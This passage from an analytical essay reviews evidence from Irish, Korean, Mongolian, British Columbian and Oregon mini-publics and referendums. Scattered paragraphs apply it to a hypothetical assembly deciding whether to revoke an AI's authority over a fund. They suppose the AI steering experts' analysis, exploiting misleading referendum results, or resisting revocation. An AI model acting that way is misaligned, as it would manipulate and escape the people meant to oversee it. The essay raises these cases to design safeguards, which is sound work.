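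Fishkin and colleagues' reply is not enough here, because the arguments are freshest on the last afternoon, but any passing effect of the event is also strongest then. Waiting ten months to ask doesn't solve the problem either, because if everyday life weakens considered opinion, the later answer will be worse.

Organisers could get some evidence about why support had fallen by reminding people of the arguments without repeating the event. Ten months on, they would send a randomly chosen half of the members the original booklet and recordings of the experts, and then survey everybody. If support returned to 55% in that half and stayed at 45% in the other, the members had probably forgotten the arguments. If it stayed at 45% in both, the result would be harder to interpret, because a booklet and recordings might fail even if the original change had come from good arguments. In Tanzania, a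 film changed no opinions until people had also discussed the subject and questioned experts. Bringing the members back to talk would avoid this problem, but it would also recreate the company and mood of the event, making it hard to tell whether those or the arguments had changed opinions.

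## Ireland's assemblies and the referendums that followed

Follow-up surveys can show whether participants keep their new opinions, but not whether other people come to share them. Ireland offers some evidence on the second question, because only a referendum can change its constitution. Several times since 2012, members of a mini-public have voted on a constitutional question before the whole electorate voted on a related one.

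Nobody designed these comparisons as experiments. An assembly's vote and the referendum could be years apart, and the questions were rarely identical. Agreement between them is also hard to interpret. Most referendum voters have not spent weekends deliberating, so if deliberation changes people's minds, members and voters should disagree fairly often. When they agree, the members may have persuaded the public, the public may already have held that view, or the same events may have influenced both.

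### We the Citizens, 2011

We the Citizens, an earlier Irish pilot assembly, had control groups but no referendum. O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter (2012), in *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change*, used it to separate the effect of information from that of deliberation. They surveyed 1,200 people by telephone and brought 100 of them together for a weekend on political reform and the country's budget deficit. Another 101 people, who had shown interest but couldn't attend, received the same papers on the deficit, and a control group received nothing. All three groups answered the questions before and after the weekend.

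Among the deliberators, opposition to a property tax fell from 58% to 40%, support for water charges rose from 62% to 85%, and opposition to selling state assets rose from 49% to 91%. The people who only received the papers showed no significant shift on any of these issues. O'Malley and colleagues conclude that deliberation, rather than information, produces the opinion change that many studies have reported. This agrees with the Tanzanian experiment, where a film changed opinions only when deliberation followed.

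The evidence is weaker than it looks from these figures. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and the deliberators were more interested in politics from the start. The deliberators also heard two experts in person and could question them. When O'Malley and colleagues measured gross change, the deliberators' opinions changed significantly more than the readers' on only two of eight questions, the sale of state assets and the return of student fees. The two experts had agreed with each other on both questions.

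So the readers may have changed their answers nearly as much, but their changes cancelled out, while the weekend shifted participants' answers in a common direction. If the experts at an assembly on revoking an AI's authority all relied on the same analysis of the fund, and the AI had produced it, their agreement could draw the members toward the same view.

### The Constitutional Convention and four referendums

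The Constitutional Convention of 2012–2014 consisted of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. It came out of a coalition deal between Fine Gael and the Labour Party. Of the two, only Labour had promised same-sex marriage. In the Convention, 79% voted to recommend same-sex marriage, and in May 2015, 62% of voters approved it.

Doyle and Walsh (2020), in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment*, followed all 28 constitutional changes that the Convention and the Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 recommended. Only four had reached a referendum, and voters passed three of them:

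| Proposal | Vote in the mini-public | Referendum |
|---|---|---|
| Allow same-sex marriage | 79% in favour | 62% in favour (2015) |
| Lower the minimum age for a president from 35 to 21 | 50% in favour, 47% against | 27% in favour (2015) |
| Change or remove the offence of blasphemy | 61% against keeping it as it was; 38% for removing it altogether | 65% for removing it (2018) |
| Change the Eighth Amendment, on abortion | 87% against keeping it in full | 66% for new wording (2018) |

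In three cases, most members and most voters took the same side, but the percentages were not especially close. On marriage, support was 17 points lower among voters than in the Convention, and on the Eighth Amendment it was 21 points lower than in the assembly. The figures for blasphemy are closest, but they concern different proposals. Most members of the Convention wanted to replace the offence with a ban on inciting religious hatred, while the government asked voters only to delete it.

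The four proposals are also an unusual selection. Doyle and Walsh found that a recommendation tended to succeed if people were already pressing for the change and the government had no strong objection to it. Governments were readier to accept changes that gave parliament more freedom than changes that limited it. For example, 83% of the Convention wanted citizens to be able to propose laws or referendums, and the government refused. It also promised to hold a referendum by the end of 2015 on lowering the voting age, but never did. If the public had voted on all 28 recommendations, it might have rejected many more.

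Changes that take power away from whoever holds it fared worst in Ireland, and revoking an AI's authority would be such a change. Even a clear recommendation from an assembly could go unimplemented if the AI or its supporters in government had to carry it out.

Doyle and Walsh could not tell how much the Convention contributed to the marriage vote. Fine Gael supported the change only after the Convention recommended it, which suggests some influence on politicians. But two years passed before the referendum, and attitudes were changing elsewhere too. England and Wales legislated for same-sex marriage in 2013, and the United States Supreme Court established a right to it in 2015.

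### The abortion ballots, April 2017

Abortion is the best-documented case. Unlike the Convention, the Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 had no politicians among its members. Its four ballots ran as follows, according to the Citizens' Assembly:

1. Members voted by 79 to 12 against keeping the Eighth Amendment in full.
2. They voted by 50 to 39 to replace or amend it rather than delete it.
3. They voted by 51 to 38 for a replacement that would explicitly authorise parliament to legislate on abortion.
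4. In recommending what the law should permit, 64% chose abortion without restriction as to reasons.

Those 64% disagreed about time limits. Of all the members who voted, about 31% wanted a limit of 12 weeks, 28% wanted 22 weeks, and 5% wanted no limit.

The second ballot caused confusion because campaigners had spent years demanding "repeal", so a vote to "replace" sounded like a defeat for them. I-CONnect's *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly* explains that the members' intentions became clear only after the later votes for a liberal law. If the assembly had stopped after two ballots, outsiders could easily have concluded that it wanted a milder ban.

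The May 2018 referendum, in which 66% voted yes, is closer to the assembly's third ballot, in which 57% of members favoured a similar constitutional provision, than to its fourth. Commentators often compare the 66% with the 64% in the fourth ballot, and the legal scholar Seána Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, calls the match "a striking correlation". But in the fourth ballot members were choosing what the law should allow, while referendum voters were deciding whether parliament could make such a law. The vote was also partly a judgement on the government's plan to allow abortion on request up to 12 weeks of pregnancy, which was published before the campaign, although voters could not accept or reject it separately.

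### Whether the members changed their minds

Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2020), in *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide*, surveyed the members throughout, but the organisers did not let the researchers ask about abortion until the third weekend. By then 55 members (62%) wanted to change the constitutional position, 26 were undecided and 8 (9%) wanted to keep it. In a national poll that the researchers used for comparison, 62% of the public also favoured repeal, but 23% opposed reform.

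A random sample of 89 people from that public would contain about 20 opponents, give or take 4, so eight is too few to put down to chance. Farrell and colleagues think conservatives chose to stay away. Media coverage of the campaign for repeal surged in October 2016, while the polling company was recruiting, and people who felt outnumbered may not have wanted to join. The organisers also turned away anyone who had campaigned on the assembly's topics or planned to, which excluded committed people on both sides.

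Another possibility is that the first two weekends had already persuaded some opponents. To check this, Farrell and colleagues used a more general question, which they had been able to ask from the start, about whether the constitution in its current form should change. At the first weekend, 5% of members disagreed, compared with 22% of the public. This supports the idea that opponents were missing from the beginning, although the question is only a rough substitute. The correlation between members' answers to it and their answers on abortion was −0.54. (It is negative because the two statements pointed in opposite directions.)

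Over the last three weekends, members became slightly more liberal on average. The shift was statistically significant among the 74 who answered at both the start and end of that period, and most of it came from undecided members. Members without a university degree changed their views more than those with one. Farrell and colleagues had no data to show whether the undecided had responded to the arguments or had drifted towards the majority.

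The result of the first ballot makes the shift in opinion look larger than it was. At the third weekend, 55 of the 63 members who had made up their minds (87%) already wanted change. In April, the ballot offered a choice between keeping the amendment in full and not keeping it, and 79 of 91 members (also 87%) voted against keeping it. This is the result we would expect if the undecided had split in the same proportion as everyone else. Deliberation may have helped them decide, but it did not create the majority for change.

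Deliberation may have mattered more for the terms of the law. In March 2017, between the third and fifth weekends, the *Irish Times/Ipsos MRBI poll* asked voters about abortion for a woman who feels that, at her age or in her situation, she could not cope. Only 28% agreed that it should be legal, and 60% were opposed. A month later, 72% of the assembly voted to allow abortion for socio-economic reasons. The difference in wording is unlikely to explain a gap of 44 points. Farrell and colleagues tracked only whether members wanted to change the constitution, so their results don't show whether members arrived with these more liberal views or formed them during the five weekends.

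### Whether the assembly changed the public's mind

On whether to change the constitution at all, the assembly mostly reflected what the public already thought. Shortly before its first meeting, The Irish Times found that 18% of voters wanted to keep the Eighth Amendment. In the March 2017 poll, after the assembly had spent three weekends on abortion, 16% did. In that poll, 38% wanted to replace the amendment with a more liberal provision and 28% wanted to remove it completely.

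It is less clear how opinion on the terms changed. In January 2018, pollsters told people that the government would probably legislate for abortion on request up to 12 weeks, and 56% still said they would vote for the constitutional change, according to The Journal's *Over half of voters are in favour of repealing the Eighth Amendment*. In the May referendum, 66% of voters did so.

Doyle and Walsh argue that the assembly put abortion on request on the political agenda and helped the public and politicians agree on a form of it. Both served on the assembly's expert advisory group, so they had a stake in this conclusion, but the sequence of events supports it. A parliamentary committee took up the assembly's recommendations, and the law passed in December 2018 largely followed them.

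However, a voter could dislike abortion on request and still accept it in order to end a near-total ban. The March question also mentioned no time limit, and some who answered no might have accepted abortion on request up to 12 weeks. The rise from 28% to 66% is therefore weak evidence of how many people changed their minds.

Farrell and colleagues accept that most voters had made up their minds long before 2018, but argue that the assembly still sped up reform, informed the debate and perhaps influenced the better-informed voters. A yes vote was not certain, since well-funded campaigns had swayed earlier Irish referendums on moral questions. Shortly before the vote, The Irish Times reported that the lead for yes had narrowed to 58–42, excluding people who were undecided or would not vote. Farrell and colleagues also cite a polling-day survey in which people who knew more about the assembly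 were more likely to vote yes. But supporters of reform had more reason to pay attention to an assembly that was recommending it, so their views may have led them to learn about the assembly, rather than the other way round.

In *Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Abortion as a Model for Democratic Change* (2018), the constitutional scholar Eoin Carolan doubts that the assembly did much to educate the public. He points out that few people watched its proceedings and that polls had already shown comfortable majorities for repeal. He attributes the referendum results more to long campaigns and to cautious politicians belatedly recognising a change in attitudes that had begun 20 or 25 years earlier. In his view, the assembly mainly informed politicians, like a "high-profile focus group" that showed them they could safely support reform.

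Carolan's account fits well with the evidence that the public wanted change, but less well with the evidence on what terms it wanted in the law. A focus group that merely reflected opinion in March 2017 would have recommended a much more restrictive law. On the terms, the assembly either led opinion or happened to contain unusually liberal members, and the surveys don't show which.

### Who took part, and who accepted the result

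Carolan also questions whether the assembly was as representative as its demographic quotas suggest. The company that recruited members found it so hard to interest people that it repeatedly asked to offer incentives, hoping to attract more than "just those who are interested in political debate and discourse". Members received no payment. Farrell, Suiter and Harris (2018), in *‘Systematizing’ constitutional deliberation*, report that 152 people filled the 99 places over 15 months and that only 76 attended the first meeting.

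In early 2018 the organisers discovered that seven new members had not been randomly selected. A recruiter had approached people whom others had suggested. The seven joined after the abortion ballots and could not have affected them, but their presence cast doubt on several close votes at a later weekend about how referendums should work. The Convention had a similar problem, as its supposedly random members included a married couple and next-door neighbours.

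For a revocation assembly, unequal willingness to take part would be a bigger danger than a careless recruiter. People content with the AI's authority may see little reason to give up five weekends, while people angry about it may volunteer readily. Critics could instead be underrepresented if they feared being watched. Farrell and colleagues suggest selecting members partly by their opinion on the issue, as Climate Assembly UK did. That would correct the balance of members' initial views, but only if the organisers had a reliable survey of the whole public and people answered the recruiters honestly.

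Carolan objects to the procedure because somebody has to decide which experts speak, in what order and on what aspects of a question, and no such decision is neutral. The assembly's chair was a former Supreme Court judge, and critics thought its material leaned heavily towards law. Carolan accepts that the assembly's organisers made these choices more consciously than the Convention's organisers had.

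Carolan's last point is about whether losers accept the verdict. Groups opposed to abortion dismissed the assembly as unrepresentative and illegitimate. But when members voted to "replace" rather than "repeal", and it briefly seemed that they might not recommend reform, some supporters of repeal made similar complaints on Twitter, questioning the experts, the members' understanding and a lawyer's influential paper. Carolan admits that Twitter is poor evidence of public opinion. Still, the episode suggests that some people judge the process by whether they like the result. In a dispute over revocation, both sides could make that harder by agreeing on the selection method, the experts and the ballot papers before anyone knew how the members leaned.

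### The family and care referendums, March 2024

The government badly lost the next two referendums to follow an assembly. Article 41.2 of the constitution recognises the value of a woman's life within the home and commits the state to try to spare mothers from having to go out to work. In the Convention, 88% had wanted to amend it. The government proposed deleting it in 2018, but a parliamentary committee delayed the plan. Parliament then set up a new Citizens' Assembly on gender equality, which began work in 2020.

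Seventy-five members of that assembly voted to delete and replace the clause, according to Law Library's *Examining the Recommendations*. The assembly recommended that the new text oblige the state "to take reasonable measures to support care within the home and wider community". A parliamentary committee's *Final Report on Unfinished Democracy* (2022) turned this into draft constitutional wording that kept both the duty to take reasonable measures and the reference to care outside the home. The government then weakened the text so that the state would only "strive to support" care, and only care within families.

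The assembly wanted the constitution to protect private and family life. The government proposed to extend the protection given to families based on marriage to families based on "other durable relationships", but did not explain in any detail which relationships would count.

Voters rejected both proposals on 8 March 2024, and 67% voted no on the family amendment. The care amendment drew a no vote of 73.9%, the highest in any Irish referendum (McMorrow, 2024, *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family*), and lost in every constituency on a turnout of 44.3%.

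Glennon contrasts this with the 2018 abortion referendum, when voters could compare a near-total ban with a published scheme for legal abortion, and the ban clearly prevented reform. In 2024 nobody had set out what carers would gain, and the existing constitution did not clearly prevent the government from helping them. The gender assembly had also divided its attention among 45 recommendations, while the earlier assembly had spent five weekends on abortion alone.

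The head of the National Women's Council, which had argued for the assembly's wording, told The Journal (2024) that some people voted no because they thought the care amendment was too weak, though she could not say how many. An interviewee in CIVICUS's *The referendums failed because the government overlooked the need to engage* estimated that about 20% of voters would have rejected the amendments in any form, and argued that many others who voted no had voted yes in 2015 and 2018. The second claim is very likely true, since the no votes were 67% and 74%.

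The public never voted on the assembly's text, and most voters had not deliberated, so the defeat doesn't show that the assembly misjudged what the public would think on reflection. It also doesn't show that the assembly's text would have passed, because a firmer duty to pay for care might have gained some votes and lost others. The government had also departed from the Convention's advice on blasphemy and won that referendum easily, so a change of wording doesn't by itself defeat a proposal.

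The defeat does show that voters can reject a proposal even when an assembly has backed change on the same subject. A survey experiment could have shown how much the wording mattered, by asking one random half of a sample how they would vote on the assembly's text and the other half how they would vote on the government's. Support of 55% for the first and 30% for the second would suggest that the redrafting caused the defeat. Support of 30% for both would probably mean that the public disagreed with the assembly or had not been persuaded that any change was necessary.

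The same thing could happen to a revocation. Suppose an assembly votes to end the AI's authority over the fund within two years and put an elected board in charge. Officials then draft a referendum that would only oblige the AI to "have regard to" public opinion. Voters who want revocation might reject this as useless, and voters who like the present arrangement would reject it too. This would be a false rejection, but the AI could cite the heavy defeat as proof that the public had never wanted to take authority back. To prevent this, the assembly would have to approve the exact text that goes to the voters.

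To address rushed campaigns, Ireland's electoral commission has since recommended that governments publish a proposed amendment at least 16 weeks before polling day, according to the campaign group Ireland Votes. The recommendation, made in the commission's report on the 2024 referendums, would give voters and campaigners more time to find out what an amendment means, but it would not stop a government from rewriting an assembly's proposal.

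Ireland's reputation abroad still rests on the votes of 2015 and 2018. *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* traces the influence of the "Irish model" on the French and British climate assemblies. The account of impact in Carnegie UK's July 2026 case study, *Citizens’ Assembly of Ireland*, mentions that two of the Convention's proposals went to a referendum in 2015, but gives only the result on marriage. It leaves out the defeat on the president's age and the defeats of 2024. In all, at least six proposals that grew out of Irish mini-publics have gone to a referendum since 2012, and voters have rejected three.

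## Cases where a mini-public judged whether to change course

No Irish government promised in advance to do whatever an assembly recommended. South Korea's president did make such a promise in 2017, when a deliberative poll considered whether to abandon two partly built nuclear reactors. The participants wanted to finish the reactors, and he obeyed, although he had pledged to scrap them. It is probably the closest precedent for a formal test of whether a country should change course. Mongolia, British Columbia and Oregon have also used mini-publics in procedures for changing the law, under quite different rules:

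| Case | Who set it up | Who framed the question | What the result needed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2017 | National government | The government | No fixed threshold | The president obeyed |
| Mongolia, 2017 and 2023 | National government, under a 2017 law | Official councils, using public suggestions | Three-quarters of parliament, to amend the constitution | Parliament later passed amendments |
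| British Columbia, 2004–09 | Provincial government | The assembly, which chose the new voting system | 60% in a referendum | Just short of 60%, then a clear defeat |
| Oregon, since 2010 | The state, by law from 2011 | Whoever proposed the ballot measure | Nothing, since the panel only advises | Voters decide each measure |

### South Korea's unfinished reactors

Moon Jae-in took office in May 2017 promising to phase out nuclear power and scrap Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors under construction near Ulsan. The work was nearly 30% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won, about $1.4 billion (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). After protests about the wasted money and lost jobs, Moon suspended construction for three months and appointed a committee to run a deliberative poll. He said his government would follow its decision "no matter what".

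The selection was unusually thorough. Pollsters interviewed 20,006 people by telephone, trying some numbers up to 14 times, and achieved a response rate of 50.1%, according to *공론화위원회 발전방안 연구* (주, 이 and 박, 2019), an evaluation from Hanyang University in Seoul. From the 5,000 to 6,000 who were willing to take part, the committee drew 500 at random, matched to the public by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. Ireland's assembly on abortion had not matched its members by opinion, and ended up with too few opponents of change.

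Participants had about a month to prepare. They received a 70-page booklet with a chapter by each side and could watch 11 online lectures. In October, 471 of them spent three days in Cheonan. Participedia describes four sessions, each with presentations from both sides, an hour of discussion in groups of nine or ten, and questions to the experts.

The committee surveyed opinion four times: in the telephone interviews, at an orientation day in September, and at the start and end of the three days. In the final survey, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to cancel them. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) gives the raw count as 275 to 196, or 58.4% for finishing, so the published figure presumably includes a statistical adjustment to match the population.

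The committee's chair said in World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* that support for finishing the reactors rose from one survey to the next in every age group, most sharply among people in their twenties and thirties. Much of the late movement came from undecided participants making up their minds. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports that about 130 participants were undecided when they arrived in Cheonan and only about 13 at the end. (The final tally includes no undecided people, so it must come from a question that required a choice.) *韓国におけるエネルギー政策転換と「民意」* (Isozaki, 2018) also reports that most of those who were undecided at first ended up supporting completion.

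The wider public did not move in the same way. In Gallup Korea's July poll, 37% wanted to continue construction and 41% were opposed. In late September, 40% wanted to continue and 41% were opposed, according to Aju Daily's *Public opinion split over proposed shutdown of two nuclear reactors*. The public could watch televised debates during these months, so publicity alone does not seem to have produced the participants' shift. But these polls are only a rough substitute for a control group, because they ended three weeks before the participants met in Cheonan and Gallup may have worded its question differently from the committee.

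In answer to a broader question, 53.2% of the participants wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to keep it at the same level and 9.7% wanted to expand it. Isozaki notes that Japanese media presented the result as a rejection of Moon's phase-out, even though most participants shared his long-term aim and apparently thought it was too soon to do without these two reactors.

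A vote on an AI's authority could be misreported in the same way. Suppose an assembly wants the AI's authority over the fund to shrink over time, but votes to leave it in charge for now because nobody has prepared a replacement. If members could vote only on whether to revoke that authority today, the AI's supporters could present the result as an endorsement.

### Weaknesses in the Korean poll

The result is unlikely to be due to chance in drawing the sample. The published margin of error was about 3.5 percentage points. If a tenth of the variation in final opinions was between the small groups, as in the earlier example, the margin would grow to about 5 points, and a majority would still favor finishing the reactors.

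Self-selection is harder to rule out. Only about half of the people the pollsters tried to reach answered the first survey, and only a quarter to 30% of those were willing to attend, so the participants came from roughly one in seven of the original sample. According to 주 and colleagues' summary, a separate verification committee found that willing and unwilling people differed in income, party and political outlook. The committee concluded that the government should treat the result as advice and not as a decision. There had also been no clear agreement beforehand on how the result would settle the matter, which would have been a serious problem in a close vote.

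The verification committee also looked for group pressure. On the reactors, about half of the small groups moved towards the nearer extreme, close to the 45% that Luskin and colleagues found across 21 deliberative polls. Opinions became more varied in 87.5% of the groups, which could reflect independent thinking or could happen because undecided people, who start in the middle, take sides.

On nuclear policy in general, opinions converged in two-thirds of the groups, and two-thirds of the groups moved towards the nearer extreme. The majority for reducing nuclear power was also narrow, so it is less secure than the majority for finishing the reactors. Most groups moved towards the views of women, people without degrees and people on low incomes. The verification committee worried that these groups were moving away from their better-informed members, but the shift is at least evidence against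 the common fear that privileged members dominate.

A few people did much of the talking, and moderators spoke so often that participants tended to address them instead of debating with one another. Participants still rated their groups favourably, with averages of 6.3 out of 7 for fairness and 6.0 for the exchange of views.

The worst difficulty was establishing the facts. Experts checked the numbers in the booklet but not its other claims, according to Participedia. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which supported construction, complained that its side had made 19 objections to the opponents' chapter. The opponents accepted two and allowed five as footnotes, but the other 12 disputed passages stayed in. These arguments delayed the booklet and left less time for study. In Cheonan, experts still argued from contradictory "facts", and participants asked to find out who was right before going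 on.

After all this, only nuclear experts averaged above 5 out of 7 for trustworthiness as a source of information, and even they fell short of 6. 주 and colleagues think this helped the case for finishing the reactors. If an AI managed the fund and kept its accounts, it might similarly be the most trusted source on what revocation would cost, while having the most at stake in the answer.

Kim and Yim, who work at a South Korean science and technology university, argue that the last presentation swayed some written answers in the final survey because participants gave too much weight to what they had heard most recently. When asked what the government should do next, a surprising number of participants mentioned local residents. The study materials had hardly discussed compensating or relocating residents, but opponents of construction had described residents' suffering just before the survey.

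Their own figures suggest another explanation. Participants referred to local people, companies or land 119 times when describing what should follow a cancellation, but only 70 when describing what should follow construction. The speech was about the harm nuclear plants do, so it should have influenced the answers about construction more. Compensation for residents and local firms after a cancellation could mean making up for the jobs and business they would lose. The speaker's side also lost the main vote by 19 points. Still, organisers of a revocation assembly would do well to leave some time between the last speech and the ballot.

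### A promise to obey

Moon accepted the result within days and ordered work to resume. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports that he asked that supporters of his pledge accept it too. He also kept to the second recommendation and ruled out new reactors.

Moon had no legal duty to do any of this. In 2018 a similar process considered reforms to university admissions, and 주 and colleagues class it as a failure because the government did not adopt the result. Moon's promise probably held because he had made it publicly, before anyone knew the outcome, and breaking it would have hurt him politically. An AI with override authority might not face such political consequences, so its promise to respect an assembly would need some means of enforcement.

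The majority for reducing nuclear power may not have lasted. In January 2026, two polls for the climate and energy ministry found that about 70% and 62% of South Koreans wanted planned new reactors to go ahead, according to Financial News' *Over 60% of the public supports nuclear power plants* (2026). These respondents had not deliberated, and they were answering a different question more than eight years later, when they may have had good reasons to want more nuclear power. Still, a government that continued to cite the 2017 poll as the considered will of the people would have a weak case. Similarly, an AI could not rely for decades on one assembly's decision to leave its authority in place.

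### Mongolia: a compulsory step before amending the constitution

Moon could have cancelled the reactors without consulting anyone, but Mongolia requires a deliberative poll for certain decisions. ConstitutionNet's *Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia* explains that, under a law of 9 February 2017, parliament must hold one before it considers amending some of the most important parts of the constitution, including provisions on parliament itself.

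The capital, Ulaanbaatar, had already tried the method. Participants there ranked 14 projects in 2015, and the mayor ordered that the city's borrowing follow their ranking, according to Stanford News (2017). Mongolia also had reason to be wary of rushing, because people had disliked the constitutional amendments of 2000 partly for how quickly politicians made them, The Asia Foundation reports.

The first national poll took place weeks after the law passed. Naran and Koenig report that 669 randomly selected citizens met on 29 and 30 April 2017. They considered six issues, including whether to add a second chamber to parliament, and the results went to the existing parliament.

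Mongolia's parliament had to hold the deliberative poll but did not have to follow the results. An amendment needs the votes of three-quarters of all members, and the governing Mongolian People's Party had enough seats to pass one alone, according to ConstitutionNet's *Mongolia’s (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform*. The poll could therefore have delayed or embarrassed the party, but it could not have prevented the party from amending the constitution.

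Mongolia's parliament passed an amendment in 2019, more than two years after the first poll, which the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia* dates to 2017. A second poll, with nearly 800 people, met in 2023, and another amendment followed. The Stanford lab credits the method with helping to change the constitution both times. That is plausible, but the governing party may already have wanted the amendments. Parliament made the final decision, so no referendum showed whether the wider public agreed.

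A Deliberative Council drew up the proposals for the 2023 poll from about 600 suggestions by experts and nearly 500 from the public, civil society and professional bodies, according to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Mongolia Holds Its Second Ever National Deliberative Poll*. The council then sent its recommendations to the chairman of parliament, Gombojavyn Zandanshatar.

Zandanshatar had proposed the 2017 law as a member of parliament, when he was also an adviser to the Stanford centre that pioneered the method. He later reported the second poll's success in Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Polling "Fosters Peace and Instigates Positive Change Among People of Mongolia"*. He had sponsored the poll, received its results and was one of the people who declared it a success. Nothing here suggests that he acted improperly, and reforms often need a determined sponsor, but a revocation procedure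 should divide these roles among people who are independent of one another and of the AI.

The strength of the Mongolian system is that politicians cannot skip the poll when they expect to dislike the result. A society could write a similar rule into an AI's mandate, requiring an assembly every five years whether or not anyone has asked to revoke the AI's authority. Some assemblies would then meet in good economic years, when nobody was tempted to take money from the fund, and organisers could compare their members' views with those of an assembly held in a recession.

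### British Columbia: two referendums on one proposal

The government of British Columbia, a Canadian province, set up a citizens' assembly in 2004 to consider how the province elected its legislature. The members could keep the existing system or propose another. They almost unanimously chose the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates and each district elects several of them. The proposal needed 60% of the vote in a 2005 referendum, and it won a majority but fell just short of 60%. In a second referendum in 2009, voters clearly rejected it.

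The threshold may have prevented a false confirmation. A firm majority in 2005 should have lasted four years, and this one did not, so a simple majority rule would have changed the voting system because of a passing preference. The threshold may instead have caused a false rejection. By 2009 the assembly was well in the past, and voters may have been less familiar with the reasons for its proposal. We can't tell from the two results which explanation is right, because most voters had not deliberated in either year.

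Because the assembly and the electorate can differ, it is also important to decide which of them a threshold applies to. If 95% of an assembly favours revoking an AI's authority but only 58% of voters agree, the proposal passes a two-thirds rule in the assembly and fails a 60% rule in a referendum. Requiring more votes to revoke authority than to grant it also gives the AI's supporters an advantage. If voters granted the authority by 55% to 45% and revoking it requires 60%, then 41% of voters can keep it in force, even though 45% could not stop it from being granted. The original voters may have intended this if they expected to be tempted to revoke the authority later, but they should have to say so when they grant it.

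By choosing a specific alternative, the British Columbian members also avoided a common problem, which is that people can want change in general and still like much of what they have. In a South Korean deliberative poll on electoral reform, for example, support for changing the rules rose from 77% to 84%, according to Stanford CDDRL's *National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform*. But support for small single-member districts, which the country already used for part of its parliament, also rose, from 43% to 56%. People could feel the same way about an AI's authority, so a large majority for "change" would not show how much of that authority they wanted to take back.

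### Oregon: advice for other voters

In British Columbia and Ireland, voters who had not deliberated judged proposals from people who had. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, in the United States, tries to narrow the gap between the two groups. A panel of 20 to 24 citizens studies a measure before the public votes on it. The members hear from campaigners on both sides and independent experts, then write a short statement of the most important facts and the best arguments for and against. The state prints the statement in the official pamphlet that goes to every voter.

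Oregon first tried having citizen panels review ballot measures in 2010, and the legislature made the reviews permanent the following year. A measure's wording is fixed before the panel meets, and the panel cannot keep it off the ballot. The first reviews lasted five days, but from 2014 the organisers cut them to three and a half to save money.

A panel this small is a poor guide to what the whole public would think. In the earlier example, where 55% of the public would be in favour after consideration, a random panel of 24 would lack a majority in favour about four times in ten. This matters less if voters use the panel's statement for its facts and arguments than if they treat the panel's leaning as a verdict. But a factual mistake in the statement would reach the whole electorate with the state's apparent approval.

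The statement can help only people who read it. Comparing readers with non-readers does not reveal its effect, because people who read official pamphlets differ from those who don't. Measuring the effect requires showing the statement to a randomly chosen half of a sample and asking everyone how they would vote. Even a widely read statement might change few opinions, as with the film in Tanzania. A statement from fellow citizens might change more because voters trust the panel, but then they would be relying on the panel's judgement more than forming their own.

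### Whether the losers accept the verdict

Political scientists call people's willingness to accept a decision that went against them as legitimate "losers' consent." A decision on whether to revoke a superintelligence's authority would need it, since a large minority would either lose a guardian they trusted or remain under one they rejected. A mini-public would find this consent particularly hard to win, because almost none of the losers would have taken part in its deliberations.

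In the Korean poll, 90.4% of participants called the process fair. Even if all the others had voted to cancel the reactors, about three-quarters of that losing side must have called it fair. But these people had taken part in the process, and they answered before the committee announced the result, so the losers did not yet know that they had lost.

Jung reports that many environmental groups said they respected the decision and drew attention to the 53.2% who wanted less nuclear power. The main opposition party, which had got the outcome it wanted on the reactors, demanded that Moon apologise for the cost of the suspension, about 100 billion won. These reactions came from organisations, so they don't show what ordinary opponents of the reactors thought. The result may have been easier to accept because each side could claim part of it, whereas a vote simply to revoke or keep an AI's authority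 would leave the losing side with nothing to claim.

A later Korean case went worse. In 2020, 145 residents of Gyeongju considered whether to expand spent fuel storage at the Wolseong nuclear plant. The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee* gives the result as 118 in favour, 16 against and 11 undecided. The newspaper also reports that anti-nuclear groups declared the process invalid, partly because it had excluded the people of nearby Ulsan. The 81% majority did not answer that objection, which was about who should have been in the sample. Opponents of a raid on the fund could make a similar complaint on behalf of later generations, who have the most to lose and cannot be selected by lottery.

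In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested losers' consent directly, using an AI-assisted voting tool instead of a mini-public. They recruited 181 people online and asked them to vote on proposals about work, such as a large rise in the minimum wage. They randomly assigned people to be interviewed by an AI about their lives and opinions, to explore a map of other people's views, to do both or to do neither. On the map, users opened the profiles of three people with different positions and listened to recordings of them describing their experiences. Everyone then faced decisions that went against their stated preferences.

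People who had explored the map considered the decisions more legitimate, trusted the process more and saw other participants as more rational and worthy of respect. They were not consistently more willing to talk to those participants, and hearing opposing views sometimes made the divisions seem larger. The sample was small. Nobody had to live with the result, also, so the effect might be weaker among people who had lost something. The findings suggest publishing mini-public members' own accounts of how they decided, including those of members who were outvoted.

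Fulay and colleagues cite earlier research finding that acceptance depends more on whether people think a process was fair than on whether they won. But some people also seem to judge fairness by the result, as in Ireland. Researchers could separate the effect of the process from that of the result by telling one random group of voters that an assembly had decided to keep the AI's authority and another that the government had, then comparing acceptance only among those who wanted the authority revoked. If 50% accepted the assembly's decision and 30% the government's, using an assembly would have raised acceptance among these voters by 20 percentage points.

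High acceptance would still not show that the decision was right. The map in Fulay and colleagues' experiment made people more accepting of decisions they disagreed with, and a language model had selected the experiences they heard. Such a tool could make a false rejection easier to accept, just as it could a sound decision.

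## Experiments with AI that persuades or assists citizens

The map in Fulay and colleagues' experiment made people more willing to accept decisions that went against them. Other researchers have tested whether AI can change what people think about the issue itself. Some had a chatbot argue for one side, while others had AI mediate or moderate a discussion between people. Members of an assembly on revocation could encounter both, for example by asking a chatbot about the fund in the evening and having another AI run their discussion the next morning.

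### What makes a chatbot persuasive

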